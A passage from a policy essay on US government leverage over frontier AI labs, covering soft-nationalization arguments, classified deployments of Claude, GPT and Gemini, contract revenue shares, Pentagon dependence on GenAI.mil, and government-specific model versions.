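A more direct objection is that the companies also influence the government. Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* (2025) revisits the proposal after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested partly nationalizing companies such as Lockheed Martin. It lists less lobbying of Congress by arms makers among the likely benefits of public ownership. If contractors can influence what the government buys, they are more than instruments of its policy. Acquisition Talk's *JK Galbraith and getting the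 wrong answers to all the right questions* (2021) says Galbraith was also wrong to think that only large corporations had enough capital to build high technology. The labs are good evidence for this criticism, since several were startups that raised private money long before they had classified contracts.

Galbraith's argument doesn't fit the labs directly, because they don't depend on defense orders. A warning from a 1975 congressional hearing fits better. Acquisition Talk's *The defense industry and the road to nationalization* (2022) reports that Judson, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, said the cumulative effect of the Pentagon's rules and reviews risked turning its suppliers into "a quasi-nationalized segment of our economy". This control comes from accumulated rules, so it can affect a company that has other customers.

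Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, developed a similar idea for the labs in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). The title refers to a process in which the government gains control over the labs, without necessarily owning them, by using more and stronger policy levers. The group expects this to happen as officials become more worried about national security. It presents the idea as a forecast and doesn't recommend any of the levers.

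The essay describes thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. On personnel, the government might first require clearances, then restrict researchers' travel, and at the extreme employ the researchers itself. On governance, it might place an adviser with the lab's leaders, then take one board seat, then control the board. It might ask for a list of the lab's large customers, later demand to approve them, and finally become the sole distributor. Contracts to develop particular AI systems are among the mildest levers.

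The essay suggests officials might stop short of taking ownership because several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and are closely tied to the rest of their business. Seizing them would invite political and legal resistance and could slow the research that officials want. In a comment under the essay, its authors add that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, such as control over cyber operations, weapons development and China's access to technology. If it can get those through other levers, ownership offers little more. One reader objected that a government frightened enough of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles.

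In one of the essay's invented scenarios, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms. The government responds by combining several levers. It requires labs to devote substantial resources to military AI, makes key researchers obtain clearances and puts its own representatives on lab boards. It buys no shares, but it decides part of each lab's research program and has a vote on the rest. Under the tests that statisticians and courts use, this would be much closer to state control than the essay's mildest scenario, in which officials fund joint research, restrict some researchers' travel and station liaisons at the labs.

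In a commentary that brings the argument up to 2026, Hurel says she thinks the US government is increasingly treating access to frontier models as a security emergency, which moves decisions away from public debate and toward a small group of officials. Her examples include the supply-chain risk designation and an export order that led Anthropic to cut off all customers from two models in June. She adds that labs have a commercial reason to offer access the law doesn't require, because being a trusted government partner can help them win contracts. But she warns that the government can also command what labs offer voluntarily.

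Hurel's most useful point is that the labs have no common standard for government access, so each one negotiates alone. She calls the result "a series of separately capturable companies". If one lab refuses a request, officials can turn to a competitor. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon accepted conditions from OpenAI that were functionally identical to Anthropic's, hours after Anthropic refused its demands. If that is right, the terms alone can't explain why the Pentagon punished one company and signed with the other. OpenAI disputes part of this comparison and says its contract has stronger safeguards than Anthropic's original one.

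An essay from CFR, the same think tank that published Nguyen and Horowitz, makes a broader version of the point. It argues that commentators have looked at the Trump administration's interventions in companies one at a time and missed a single, evolving pattern. Whether separate interventions add up to control is the difficult part of the second view. The argument needs four steps:

1. Officials can grant or withhold several things that a lab values.
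2. They can use these powers together, for the same purpose.
3. The lab gives way because losing everything at once would cost more than complying.
4. It gives way on its general policy, and not only on its government work.

The second step matters so much because it can greatly increase a lab's expected loss from refusing a request, even when the contract stays the same size. Suppose that Fernhill, the fictional lab from the earlier sections, earns 4 percent of its revenue from classified work and 35 percent from foreign customers. A Pentagon official asks it to drop a restriction from the terms of its public model. If Fernhill risked only the contract by refusing, it would lose 4 percent of its revenue. But even if the official makes no threat, Fernhill might see a one in ten chance that the Commerce Department would then block its foreign sales. Its expected loss would be 4 percent plus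 a tenth of 35 percent, or 7.5 percent. At an even chance, it would be 21.5 percent.

Critics of the Anthropic designation care about its effect on other labs because a public example can make every lab expect worse consequences for refusing, even if officials never use the same power again. Hurel calls Anthropic the public example of what the government can do.

Still, Fernhill's fear could be mistaken. Different agencies control contracts, clearances and exports under different laws, and their officials often want different things. Courts can block a measure, and Congress can limit it. Using these controls can also hurt the government. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense and the other author of the pair, asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

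The fourth step is also weak. Most of the levers on the 2024 list let officials block something but, like the president's vetoes at U.S. Steel, don't by themselves set a company's strategy. A government that vetoed ten of Fernhill's customers would greatly influence its sales but might have no influence over what the lab researched next.

The argument can also make ordinary contact look like control. When a reader of *Soft Nationalization* pointed out that contracts and some forms of oversight fall well short of nationalization, its authors agreed that the term fits many of the individual levers poorly. Another reader wondered whether government pressure led OpenAI to put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, on its board. The authors found the question interesting, but neither they nor the reader offered evidence of pressure, and OpenAI may just have wanted someone who knew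 about security.

### A state that depends on its suppliers

The third view starts from the military's position rather than the lab's. In Nguyen's account, national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own. Cloud companies built the computing power, and frontier labs built the models. The government is one of the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On this account, its demands on the labs are attempts to regain some of the control it had when it designed more of its own technology.

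The White House argues from democratic authority. Its fact sheet describes a chain of command in which troops answer to an elected president. Commanders and agency heads answer for how their people use AI. A vendor that could switch off a model during an operation, or change it so that it refused an order, would have a veto over a military decision, even though voters didn't elect the vendor and can't remove it. The administration therefore wants anyone who would disable, degrade or modify a system its forces depend on to get approval first. It also wants models from several vendors, because it blames the previous administration for leaving the military too dependent on one.

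The same reasoning lies behind the Pentagon's demand to use models for "all lawful purposes". On this view, the law already limits what soldiers and intelligence officers may do, and a company should not add its own limits to decisions for which elected officials are responsible. But Nguyen notes that this leaves open whether the executive branch, the courts, Congress or the lab has the authority to say what is lawful. He thinks Congress should set the limits.

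Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the argument much further. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Soon afterwards he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, and launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The fund gives him a financial interest in how others see the subject, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

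In *IV. The Project* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that some form of government AGI project will begin by 2027 or 2028. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military technology, and argues that if private companies built it, an unelected chief executive could have the power to overthrow the government. Democracies, he says, have learned to put their most dangerous weapons under civilian authorities restrained by courts, legislatures and professional norms. He writes that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".

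He also thinks companies are badly placed to handle the safety of such systems. If its safety measurements looked doubtful, a lab might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the current model and was catching up. Competition would push each lab to continue. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would decide well, but he prefers it to leaving the decision to startups.

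His case for state protection against spies is more concrete. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), he says a foreign state would want to steal both a model's weights and the research methods for making the next model. Anyone who copies the weights has the finished model, while an employee could pass on the methods in a conversation. He reports a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal an AGI's weights even after a private crash program, if the theft were its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

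A company cannot provide some of the security measures Aschenbrenner wants. The government can subject employees to intense vetting, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets, put data centers under military-style protection, and have the NSA attack a lab's systems repeatedly to find weaknesses. Aschenbrenner also argues that if security slowed one lab's research by 10 percent, that lab would fall behind its competitors and might refuse to accept the delay. The country would gain if every lab accepted it, because the country would still have a lead with research at 90 percent of full speed but would lose that lead if the research were stolen.

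Other writers share all or part of the conclusion. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, and notes that a congressional advisory commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In a War on the Rocks essay (2025), a longtime critic of excessive government secrecy still argues that labs working on superintelligence should be treated as "strategic national assets", and that making them disclose more about their work is not enough.

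The security premise is plausible, but its supporters disagree about how much protection would be enough. RAND, a research organization, has proposed five levels of security for model weights, with level 5 meant to withstand the most capable states. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security staff, placed most labs at level 2 or 3 and said that level 5 might take five years of research and development. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* points out that RAND's own experts disagreed sharply. Some thought that level 3 could stop every attacker. Others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states, in which case even a government project would fail to protect its weights from them.

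Governments also lose secrets. Aschenbrenner admits that Washington's record is imperfect, and his examples of what spies can do include the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The talk on model weights concludes that labs will probably need government help, but that this help brings its own risks. It favors a partnership between companies and the state. The labs would stay private, but their independence would depend on the partnership's terms.

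The argument from voters has a different weakness, since voters can punish officials only for what they can find out, and secrecy severely limits that. Aschenbrenner himself observes that neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about the original Manhattan Project, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the key officials of any new one. Horowitz supports accountability through the chain of command but says it works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. He doubts that people will trust the current White House to do so.

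Even if all the premises were true, controlling how soldiers use a model would not require controlling the company that made it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the most sensitive part of a military AI system is often the context around the model, such as secret documents and plans. Agencies already know how to protect those without locking down the underlying model or recruiting an entire industry. The essay also notes that most military technologies do not follow the pattern of the atomic bomb, and that bombers and submarines rely heavily on private supply chains.

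Fernhill could give the Pentagon what it needs under an ordinary contract. It could deliver a copy of its model to a classified network and agree not to alter or disable that copy without approval. Officers would decide how to use the copy, within the law, while Fernhill's board decided what the public model does, whom to hire and what to build next. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this separation. He expects arrangements like Boeing's, in which companies eventually sell civilian versions freely. But he expects the leading labs to merge first, more or less voluntarily, and their core researchers to move to a secure site.

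The reply works less well over time. Fernhill's copy will become outdated, and the Pentagon will want the next model. If other labs offer something nearly as good, the Pentagon can buy from them. If Fernhill is far ahead, officials have a reason to influence how it trains that model, and they start to control the company as well as the tool. The reply also doesn't address the argument from espionage. If the public model's weights are a dangerous secret, protecting them means controlling Fernhill's buildings, staff and research, whether or not any soldier uses the model. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore justifies much more state control than the White House's does, but only if models become as dangerous as he expects and government protection works.

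### Where the three views part

The second and third views can predict the same outcome. If a government put its people on a lab's board and moved the lab's researchers into secure facilities, that would match what both *Soft Nationalization* and Aschenbrenner predict. The two views differ on who had more power beforehand, and on whether such control is dangerous or something a democracy needs. Evidence can help resolve the first disagreement, and can help test the supplier view's claim that no such control is developing. The table shows what an observer should expect to see under each view.

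| Point of disagreement | If labs are ordinary suppliers | If levers add up to control | If the state is the weaker party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual dependence | Either side could end the work and recover | The lab would lose much more than the contract | The Pentagon would struggle to replace the model |
| Control after delivery | The contract settles it for the government version only | Government terms spread to the public model | The vendor could alter or disable a tool in use |
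| Choice of staff | Clearances matter only for classified jobs | Clearance rules influence hiring across the lab | The lab's own vetting lets in people who could spy or sabotage |
| Security help | Agencies help the lab as they would any victim of spying | Help brings official access and obligations | The lab cannot stop foreign states without it |
| Cost of refusal | The lab loses the contract | Officials target its other business | Officials have little to threaten the lab with |
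| Need for a contract | Without one, the state has only its general laws | The state has other levers and can act without one | The state lacks the powers it needs over unwilling labs |

The last row could change how to interpret the others. If officials can already direct a lab that has no classified contract, turning down classified work would do little to protect its independence. Clearances and classified networks would be only a small part of the government's power over it.

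## Which models run on classified networks, and who depends on whom

The public record is patchy on which models soldiers and analysts use on classified networks, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the Pentagon or a lab would lose more if they stopped working together. Companies often announce contracts and approvals, but they and their customers say little about daily use. A lab may sign an agreement months before officials accredit its model, and an accredited model may have few users.

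### How the first models arrived

Microsoft ran the first frontier model known to be on an American classified cloud. In May 2024 it confirmed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). The service had no connection to the internet, and the model could read users' files but did not learn from them. Intelligence officials still had to test it. About eight months later, in January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI, through which customers rent OpenAI's models, had met Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' standard for approving computer systems. FedScoop reported that agencies could then use GPT-4o, a newer model, for top-secret work.

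The Pentagon has its own approvals, and DISA cleared the same service for IL6 in early February 2025. Microsoft (2025) could then advertise OpenAI's models for government data at every classification level. Top Secret approval came before Secret because different officials apply different standards. Google's isolated cloud was approved in the same order. Intelligence agencies could use it for Secret and Top Secret work from April 2024, according to Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. Palmer (2025), a Google executive, announced its IL6 authorization 13 months later. Google Cloud also offers its Gemini models on that cloud, though this doesn't establish that any classified customer had switched them on.

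Anthropic reached classified networks through other companies' approvals. In November 2024, it announced with Palantir and AWS that intelligence and defense agencies could use its Claude models inside Palantir's IL6 environment, which ran on AWS's cloud. Federal News Network calls Anthropic the first AI company to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached a classified cloud earlier, but Microsoft ran that service.

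In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, so the model would run on the government's own machine rather than in a company's cloud. Los Alamos was moving Venado to a classified network for researchers at the three laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons. The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's impact levels don't apply to them.

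The Pentagon began dealing directly with the labs on a larger scale in July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts*. More than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, became public after a lawsuit by The Intercept, which described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Later amendments added deliverables, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

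### From signature to use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to extend its contract to classified networks without limits on military use, and the Pentagon turned to the other three companies. OpenAI's contract amendment is dated 27 February and is the only contract for a classified deployment among the documents The Intercept had received by September.

The agreements of 1 May 2026 expanded the group to eight companies. The Department of War said in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* that all eight would "provide resources" to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, make frontier models. Reflection is a young developer backed by NVIDIA, which makes both chips and models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle provide accredited clouds. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With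 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle says it runs 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with environments for Top Secret and special access programs.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that officials did not say how much, "if anything", they were paying the eight companies. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish whether all eight already had authorization or some were on a faster path to it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions.

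Meta is not among the eight. It has published the weights of its Llama models, and in November 2024 it allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use them. An agency can therefore run Llama on a classified machine without a contract with Meta, and possibly without Meta ever knowing.

The launches the Pentagon has announced since May are unclassified. On 31 August it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, its AI website for troops, civilian staff and contractors. Both are cleared for IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they don't want people to use the site's models for combat.

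Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil runs on classified networks. On 30 June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said his office was still "looking at" taking GenAI.mil to higher levels. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, quotes him but also reports that the site already hosts seven companies' products at IL6 and IL7. Edwards probably confused this with the May agreements. At the end of August, Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) described the classified tools as a separate effort that the Pentagon was still developing and testing. The Pentagon may still have opened a classified service without announcing it.

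The evidence of actual classified use is strongest for Claude. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), published by The New York Times in early March, described Claude as widely used inside the Pentagon, mostly because of Palantir. Two people familiar with the technology told the Times that American forces were using it in the war against Iran. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that the regional command used Claude for tasks that included identifying targets. Even Anthropic may not know the details. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in one particular airstrike.

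The Times guide also said that the military was not yet using the other three labs' models on classified systems. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had been available in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds since January, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT 5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government*. The guide was probably describing the labs' own Pentagon pilots, or else the model was available in an accredited cloud but had no military users. Either way, OpenAI's presence on classified networks is better documented through Microsoft than directly.

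The table gives the public record for each model developer through August 2026. "Available" means an operator offers the model on the network. "In use" means someone other than the seller has reported that people use it.

| Lab | Model | Network level | Route | Status and date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude | Classified, including IL6 | Through Palantir and AWS | In use, March 2026, while under an order to remove it | *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* |
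| OpenAI | GPT-5.2; later models not named | Secret and Top Secret; IL6 and IL7 by agreement | Through Microsoft; direct since February 2026 | Available through Microsoft, January 2026; direct use unconfirmed | Microsoft; The Intercept |
| Google | Gemini | IL6 and IL7 by agreement | Direct, with its own isolated cloud | Cloud accredited for IL6, May 2025; agreement announced May 2026; classified use unconfirmed | Palmer; Department of War |
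| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok | IL6 and IL7 by agreement; IL5 live | Direct | Agreement announced May 2026; live only at IL5, August 2026 | Department of War; Vincent |
| NVIDIA and Reflection | Not named | IL6 and IL7 by agreement | Direct | Agreements announced May 2026; use unconfirmed | Department of War |

### What the contracts are worth to the labs

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's July 2025 contract runs for two years. If the Pentagon spends the full $200 million, OpenAI will receive an average of $100 million a year. That total is a ceiling, the most that the government may pay, and it may pay much less.

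OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion. The figure comes from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The contract's share is therefore at most:

$100 million ÷ $13,070 million ≈ 0.8 percent

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives Anthropic's reported revenue as $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $19.2 billion a year at that rate. Pentagon spending of $100 million a year would be about 0.5 percent of that. It would be about 0.025 percent of revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025. Both shares would double if the Pentagon spent everything in one year, but they would still be tiny next to Lockheed's 72 percent.

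Anthropic has since said in the prospectus for its planned share offering that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. That figure covers all agencies, not only the Pentagon. It may understate what Anthropic could have earned from them, because the president had ordered agencies in February to stop using the company.

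The sum for OpenAI is less complete because it covers one contract and leaves out other agencies and any revenue OpenAI receives through Microsoft's classified clouds. SpaceX is even harder to compare. It told investors in a filing that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business, and that it could lose existing and future work if those relationships worsened. This presumably refers mostly to rockets and satellites. But the same company now makes Grok and launches government satellites, so a dispute over Grok could endanger contracts worth far more than Grok's military sales. Of the labs with a classified agreement, SpaceX probably has the most government revenue to lose.

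A lab can also earn almost nothing from a government customer and still care a great deal about keeping it. Google sells Gemini to federal agencies for $0.47 per agency under a deal that expires in November 2026, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*. Google must want something besides that revenue. It may expect to raise the price once agencies rely on Gemini, or it may value the endorsement.

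### Why a small share can mislead

A lab that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from the government can survive losing its government contracts, which supports the view that labs are ordinary suppliers. This holds as long as the damage is limited to those contracts, but there are several ways the damage could spread further.

When an agency uses Claude through Palantir, the agency pays Palantir and Palantir pays Anthropic. Anthropic may record that as a sale to a business, which would understate its sales to government. The correction is probably small, since even $300 million of such sales would be 1.6 percent of $19.2 billion.

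Contractors' own use of a lab's models could matter more than the lab's government sales. An engineering firm that builds parts for the Pentagon may also use a lab's model to write ordinary software. If officials turn against the lab, the firm has to work out which of its projects may still use the model, and its lawyers may find it simpler to drop the model everywhere. Suppose Fernhill, the fictional lab from earlier sections, has revenue of $10 billion, including $80 million from agencies, $120 million through an intermediary, and $1.5 billion from companies that also do defense work.

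- If only the agencies leave, Fernhill loses 0.8 percent of its revenue.
- If the intermediary drops it too, it loses 2 percent.
- If the contractors also stop using it on defense projects, and those make up a fifth of their use, the loss is 5 percent.
- If the contractors abandon it altogether, the loss is 17 percent.

In all four cases, Fernhill could truthfully tell investors that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, so the published share can't answer the question. Because the numbers are invented, they don't show how large the effect is for a real lab.

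Labs also depend on suppliers, some of which have close ties to the Pentagon. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to AWS and reportedly rents computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment. The xAI contract alone comes to $15 billion a year, or 150 times the yearly average under the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract. AWS and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both signed agreements with the Pentagon in May. If officials made either company choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Anthropic could lose computing power it relies on. But AWS and SpaceX would have a reason to resist, because they would lose an enormous customer.

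OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft for both computing power and part of its government business. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft also operates the classified clouds through which agencies reach OpenAI's models.

Reputational effects are the hardest to measure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause it "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), customers might delay purchases, decide against them or ask for extra contractual protection. Mint contrasts this with SpaceX's filing, which discussed losing government business. Anthropic wrote that the government's opinion of it could affect customers and partners who have nothing to do with the government.

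Risk factors are weak evidence of actual damage. Lawyers put them in a prospectus so that investors can't later sue over an undisclosed danger, and Anthropic's run to about 94 pages, with no estimate of how likely each danger is. The same Reuters report says the offering could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, so investors evidently don't expect the quarrel to ruin the company. Still, if Anthropic thought its exposure ended at 1 percent of revenue, it would have little reason to describe these wider effects in such detail.

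Classified work gives a lab information as well as money. Under the July 2025 contracts, the Pentagon could share test datasets for military uses, brief the labs on missions and threats, and tell them about its plans for adopting AI. A lab without a contract would find this hard to get. However, the information mostly helps a lab sell to the military, so a lab that gave up defense work would no longer need much of it. The labs also don't get new training data from GenAI.mil. OpenAI says data from the platform stays inside the government's environment and doesn't go into OpenAI's public or commercial models, according to Military Times.

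### How much the Pentagon relies on the labs

GenAI.mil's user counts are the only public series on how many people in the Pentagon use commercial AI. The platform had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million in February, and the Pentagon gave 1.3 million on 1 May. The count had reached 1.5 million by mid-June (Constantin, 2026) and almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August it was just over 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel (MeriTalk, *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*).

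More than half of the department had tried the site within nine months, and then growth almost stopped. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily users", but the other accounts give a count of unique users, meaning anyone who has ever logged in, which is a much weaker measure of dependence.

Use appears fairly light, judging by the Pentagon's other numbers. It said in May that 1.3 million people had written "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means between 20 and 100 million, the average user wrote between 3 and 15 prompts a month. Some people use the models much more than the average, and the hundreds of thousands of automated agents set up by then may do a lot of work with few prompts. But a typical user who writes a few prompts a month could go back to the old way of working without much trouble.

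Some commands have tied themselves more closely to GenAI.mil. A Navy memorandum in January made it the mandatory tool for generative AI at its security level and told Navy and Marine Corps organizations to move to it by 30 April. In May, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. Military Times reports that the job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. If these figures are accurate, the corps cut the time by at least three quarters, but the Pentagon was promoting its own program and nobody has published a comparison of the quality of the orders. The corps would find it hard to give up the tool if it had reassigned the staff who used to do the work.

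Everything above concerns unclassified work. Most of the evidence about how much classified work depends on AI models comes from the attempt to remove Claude. In February 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he was "pretty confident" that it could do so quickly and without major disruption. But according to Federal News Network, military users had been slow to give Claude up by May, and people across the government widely considered it better than its competitors. It's unclear how much Claude was still in use when the six months ran out at the end of August.

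The slow removal of Claude is weak evidence that the Pentagon couldn't manage without it. Users may have been waiting to see whether the courts would overturn the ban, or may have put off a task they disliked. The reported use in Iran is stronger evidence, because commanders had a serious reason to keep a tool that already worked. But it doesn't show that the campaign depended on Claude, since nobody outside the military knows what the command would have done with a different model or with none.

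Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA was reportedly using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the public could not yet buy. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, which was then calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The report is secondhand and gives no detail on the scale of use. If it's right, some officials who understand the technology unusually well thought the model worth keeping despite their own department's policy. It also implies that Anthropic, or a partner with access, was willing to supply the model during the dispute, so both sides apparently had something to lose by ending the arrangement.

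The Pentagon relies on the labs' judgment as well as their software. Under the July 2025 contracts, the companies comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that asking companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The Pentagon may also struggle to judge when it could do without a lab, because it relies partly on that lab's advice.

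### How long it takes to change suppliers

The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude in classified work, but it took longer than that to add each of two other models to GenAI.mil, an unclassified website. The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI around the time the site opened in December 2025, and Grok went live almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026. OpenAI began preparing its model in February and expected to launch in early July, but it also went live on 31 August, almost seven months after preparation started.

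A former defense official described the process to Nextgov as "arduous". DISA finds the computing power, tracks users and their security conditions, and assembles the data the model will need. The NSA looks for ways an attacker could get into the system or the model could get out of it.

Replacing Claude need not take that long. OpenAI's models had been approved for Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds for about a year when the dispute began, so an office that needed help with summaries or computer code could have switched to one of them fairly quickly. Switching would have been harder for an office that used Claude inside Palantir's software. Palantir would have had to connect another model and check that it gave usable results in the same workflow, and users would have had to learn what mistakes it tends to make. The time it takes to replace a model thus depends more on what people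 have built around it than on whether a competitor exists.

The Pentagon has responded by buying from several vendors at once. Michael told CNBC on 1 May that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and added that the one partner had not wanted to work with the Pentagon on its terms. In August, officials repeated the point, describing Grok's arrival as a way of "eliminating vendor lock". Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who previously advised the Pentagon, told DefenseScoop that access to several models also helps users learn, since they can compare answers and see the systems' different strengths.

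The policy weakens each lab's bargaining position. If four companies can supply a similar model, none of them can get much by threatening to leave. But the Pentagon was slow to follow its own policy. GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for almost nine months, and its plan to add Claude collapsed in the dispute. The new list of eight companies also gives less variety than it seems to, because some of them depend on others. AWS, Microsoft and Oracle operate machines that other companies' models may run on, and NVIDIA both backs Reflection and makes many of the chips the others use. A failure or dispute at one cloud operator could take several models offline at once.

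Open models, which Michael described as a new effort for the department, could reduce the Pentagon's dependence on AI developers more than adding another ordinary vendor would. Once the Pentagon has the weights and the right to use them, it can keep running the model on its own machines even if the developer goes bankrupt or objects. It would still need engineers to maintain the system, and a newer version if the old one falls behind.

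OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff set up and use the company's system, including at the combatant commands that direct operations. These engineers should make the model more useful, but they may also make it harder to replace, because OpenAI employees will hold some of the knowledge about how it fits into a command's work.

Buying from several vendors protects the Pentagon best when their models are about equally good, as they may be for planning documents and routine analysis. It protects much less if one lab is well ahead at something the government badly wants, such as finding software flaws before an enemy does. Officials could then have agreements with eight other suppliers and still want a ninth. This is probably the simplest explanation for the NSA's reported use of Mythos.

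## Government versions of models and who controls them after delivery

An analyst on a classified network may use a model that behaves differently from the public product of the same name. The lab may have trained it to refuse less or put different filters around it, and the analyst's agency may be able to keep using it after the lab has withdrawn it everywhere else. How much control the lab keeps depends on the contract and on whose machines run the model.

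### What can differ

A model may refuse a request because of its training or because of the filters around it. Suppose an analyst pastes in a report marked Secret and asks for a summary. If the lab trained the model to avoid leaked secrets, the tendency to refuse is in the weights, and removing it takes further training. That produces a second set of weights, which the lab has to test and maintain alongside the first. If a separate classifier blocked the request, whoever runs the classifier can loosen it or turn it off in minutes without changing the weights. The operator can also change the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which takes no training either.

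The usage policy is a written rule about what customers may do. A lab can let an intelligence agency do things it forbids ordinary users to do, without changing any software. But a policy restrains a customer only if the customer obeys it or the lab detects violations.

Government versions can also follow a different update schedule. A lab decides when to retire old public models, but an agency that has spent months testing a version may want to keep it.

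When a lab and the government disagree, the lab's control over the model depends on who holds the weights. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can switch it off and can often read the logs. If it runs in another company's accredited cloud, the lab needs that company's help. If the weights are on a government machine, as OpenAI agreed for the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, the government can physically keep using them without the lab.

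### What the makers disclose

Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a custom set of models for American national security customers, in June 2025. According to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025), agencies at the highest level of national security were already using the models, and only people who work in classified environments can get access. Anthropic claims that the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in the languages and dialects the agencies need, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better. It says it built them on feedback from government customers and gave them the same safety testing as its other models.

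The announcement doesn't give the test results or say how often Claude Gov refuses compared with the public Claude. The two models can get different results on the same tests, and a model built to refuse less should answer at least some questions differently. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether it changed the weights, the filters or both, or who can read the logs.

Customers apparently valued the custom work. In February 2026 a senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic's competitors "are just behind" in specialized government applications (*Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official was threatening to drop Anthropic at the time and had no obvious reason to praise its product.

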